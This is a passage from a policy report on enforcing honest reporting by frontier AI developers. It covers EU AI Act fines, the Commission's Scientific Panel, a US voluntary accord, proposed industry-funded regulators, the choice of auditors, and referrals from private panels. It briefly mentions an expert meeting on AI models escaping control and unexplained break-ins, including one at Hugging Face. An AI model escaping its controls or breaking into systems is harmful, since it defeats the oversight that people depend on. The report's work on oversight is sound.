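The European Union has much greater powers than a private panel. Under the AI Act of 2024, the European Commission can demand documents and information from developers of general-purpose models. It can also test the models itself or appoint independent experts to do so. These enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking its obligations, refusing access to a model, or giving the Commission incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

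The maximum fine for a developer with annual revenue of $30 billion would be $900 million, more than the $750 million loss needed to deter misreporting in the earlier example. The Commission does not appear to have announced any such fine by late November 2026, and it might impose much less than the maximum.

The rule on misleading information covers only what a developer tells the Commission, so a misleading sentence on the company's website would not break it by itself. But the Commission could ask the developer for all its test results, and the developer would risk a fine if its reply left out the same results as the website.

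The law also created a Scientific Panel to advise the Commission's AI Office and national authorities. According to the European Commission, it has 60 independent experts on renewable two-year terms, with at most three from any country. The panel can alert the AI Office to serious risks from a model and advise on how to evaluate models. It can also ask the Commission to request information the panel needs from a developer. But the experts can't demand it themselves, and the Commission decides whether to fine anyone. On 9 October 2026 they held a special meeting about models escaping control and related technical developments.

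Several members know the disputes described in this report well, including Miles Brundage; Hjalmar Wijk, who helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in; and Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, one of OpenAI's assessors. The Commission needs their expertise, but some of them would have obvious conflicts in a case about OpenAI. The Commission publishes every member's biography and declaration of interests, so outsiders can raise objections, and a panel of 60 can spare a few members more easily than a panel of seven can.

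The Scientific Panel is the nearest existing equivalent to an expert panel with law behind it, but its job is to warn and advise about risks. Someone who thinks a system card is misleading has no right to have the panel hear the complaint and publish an answer. A company that builds its own product on a developer's model can complain to the AI Office about suspected breaches of the law, and it could attach a private panel's finding.

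### The White House accord and a regulator funded by industry

The American federal government has so far preferred voluntary commitments to law. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of the board. Trump called it morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court. He had asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing", and his administration has not explained how it will monitor them, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). The accord might still help a panel indirectly, because a company's false public claim to have met these commitments could mislead readers just as a false test score could.

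On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, proposed something stronger, an American standards body, funded by industry, that would test models for dangerous hacking, biological and deceptive capabilities. Faegre Drinker's *AI Briefing* (2026) reports that he based it partly on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American securities brokers. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, but going through the process would later become a condition of releasing a model in the United States. The standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since begun to plan follows the same pattern.

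FINRA is private, but its power depends on the law, which requires most securities firms that deal with the public to belong to it. It can therefore demand records from a member and expel one that refuses, which usually puts the firm out of business. The federal Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises FINRA and can overturn its decisions. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a brokerage before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because a private body might otherwise be exercising government power without enough control. Hassabis's body would lack FINRA's power over its members during its voluntary period, since a developer could leave and continue to sell its models.

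In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy support the general idea but want answers to several questions about its independence and access. Nguyen was the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, and Tabassi advised the government's standards institute on AI. They recommend that AI companies pay for shared testing tools but not for the work of deciding what "safe" means. They would also link each company's funding to model access, including access to unreleased models, so that the company couldn't quietly withdraw either. This link would also suit a panel on misreporting. Without it, a developer could stop answering the panel's questions but keep paying its annual contribution and gain a reputation for supporting oversight.

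### Who chooses the referee?

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed independent verification organisations, which would audit how they manage risk and report to federal overseers. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, argue that without such checks the public learns about failures only when companies choose to disclose them. Freedman runs Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes this kind of law. Their argument is stronger for Anthropic's break-ins at three companies, which nobody detected when they happened, than for the attack on Hugging Face, whose own security team noticed suspicious activity.

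In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, the law professor Gabriel Weil (2026) objects that under this bill and similar laws, developers would typically choose and pay their verifiers, so they could shop around for the most lenient one. He compares this with the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which banks paid to rate the securities they were selling. Competition between the agencies pushed them to give good ratings. Weil thinks the problem is worse if a passing grade also protects the developer from lawsuits.

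Supporters of licensing reply that the government can revoke the licence of a verifier that is too lenient. Weil answers that officials would need enough expertise to challenge the verifier's technical judgements, and that if they had it, there would be much less reason to use private verifiers. This is a little too strong, because officials could check a random sample of a verifier's work, as the researchers in Gujarat did with pollution readings, and this would take far fewer experts than doing all of the work themselves. But they would still need some experts who could recognise a weak test.

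Another reply is to take the choice of verifier away from the developer. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation sets out a gradual way to do this in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*. Government examiners would do all the checking at first. Later, each developer would choose one accredited verifier for each area of risk, alongside the government's examiners. If enough good verifiers emerged, the government would usually assign a second verifier in place of its own examiners, but it would always do some of the examinations itself. A developer could still choose a lenient verifier, but it would have to expect that verifier's findings to be compared with those of one it hadn't chosen. The Gujarat trial gives some support for assigning inspectors this way.

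Brundage and colleagues would keep private auditors but supervise them. They propose standard terms of engagement, so that companies can't shop for favourable auditors, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry. They also want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The government would have final approval of the standards. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies.

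Brundage and his co-authors also propose four levels of assurance, which would tell readers how much an audit can prove. They want the leading developers to reach the second level soon, and they consider the two highest levels not yet feasible. At the lowest level, which is the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and mostly examine a particular system. At the second, they use more confidential information and rely less on the company's word. Only at the top level could auditors rule out significant deception by the company.

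A panel on misreporting can prove that a developer left out a result by finding a single log, without reaching the highest level of assurance. It would need that level to declare that the developer hid nothing, and nobody can yet provide it. If the panel finds no omission, it can say only that it found none in the records it examined.

Weil's own solution is to make developers buy liability insurance. An insurer loses money if it underestimates the harm a model will cause, so it has a reason to check the developer's tests carefully. Weil accepts that this works poorly for the most extreme disasters, which no insurer could afford to cover. It would also work unevenly against misreporting. Insurers can often refuse to pay if a customer lied about something important when buying the policy, so developers would have a strong reason to tell their insurers the truth. But the insurer could know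 the real scores while the public read a misleading system card. And if the model never caused any harm, nobody would make a claim that might expose the lie.

A panel would avoid part of this problem if it picked its members at random and paid them from a common fund, but developers would still choose whether to join. If two panels were competing for developers, a developer could join the more lenient one, as Weil fears. A law could prevent this by recognising only panels that met the same conditions.

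### A government tester that stopped publishing

Official status doesn't guarantee independence. In April 2026 the US government hired a director for its AI testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and since then the head of the centre's parent institute has also been the centre's acting director.

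The centre had stopped publishing its reports on AI models by August, when Congress started asking why. According to the Associated Press, some critics of the centre's informal reporting to the White House fear that officials could change or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others argue that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Its budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

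None of this proves that anyone has changed a test result. But a centre that doesn't publish can't show that it is independent, and a developer's critics can't compare the centre's results with the company's. A private panel with its own money and secure terms of office could publish a finding that embarrassed both a developer and the government. It would lose that advantage if a minister could dismiss its members or cut its budget.

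### How a private finding could lead to official action

The simplest way for a panel to help an authority is to explain the evidence. Suppose the panel finds that a system card left out a score above the threshold, and refers the case to Bonta's office. The panel could tell the office which logs matter, which staff to question and why the number of attempts changes the result, and the office could then subpoena the records. In court, the office would probably need those records and an expert whom the developer's lawyers could cross-examine, because a judge wouldn't accept the panel's report alone as proof. The panel should record where each piece of evidence came from, and ask its members before a case starts whether they would be willing to testify.

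A finding could also weaken a developer's defence under SB 53. A company that made an honest mistake could say that its statement was reasonable at the time. That defence would be much harder to believe if the company repeated the statement in its next system card after the panel had explained in detail why it was misleading. The panel would not have imposed a penalty, but it would have made one more likely. This is a good reason to send findings to the developer's senior managers and board, so that they can't later claim they didn't know.

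A developer's lawyers will tell its staff to say little to a panel that might pass their answers to a prosecutor. Congress faced a similar problem with aircraft accidents. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes to prevent more of them, and federal law bars people who sue for damages over an accident from using the board's reports as evidence, though they can still use much of the underlying factual evidence. A legislature could treat an AI panel's conclusions the same way, while leaving prosecutors free to obtain the logs themselves. Without such a law, the panel can only warn witnesses about what it might disclose.

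Regulators could also give a panel's referral a defined effect. In ARI's plan, an incident report or a whistleblower can prompt a special government examination of a developer, and legislators could let a recognised panel's finding do the same. For immediate dangers, ARI would let senior officials halt a model's development or use, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. A panel that takes nine weeks to reach a finding would be too slow for such cases, although it could pass on urgent evidence the day it found it.

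If a voluntary panel worked well for a few years, legislators could fill the gaps in its agreements. They could require developers to keep test logs, protect employees and contractors who speak to the panel, and give its members immunity like that of medical reviewers. A penalty for refusing to produce records would help most, because it would apply even to developers that had never joined. Britain's Takeover Panel operated for decades before it gained a legal basis, and the experts Newsom has asked to review California's laws could consider something similar for AI.

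A panel can have legal backing without a minister controlling its appointments. California recognises verification organisations without choosing their members. It could do the same for panels by publishing conditions on conflicts of interest, fair hearings and confidentiality, and giving the legal protections to any panel that met them.
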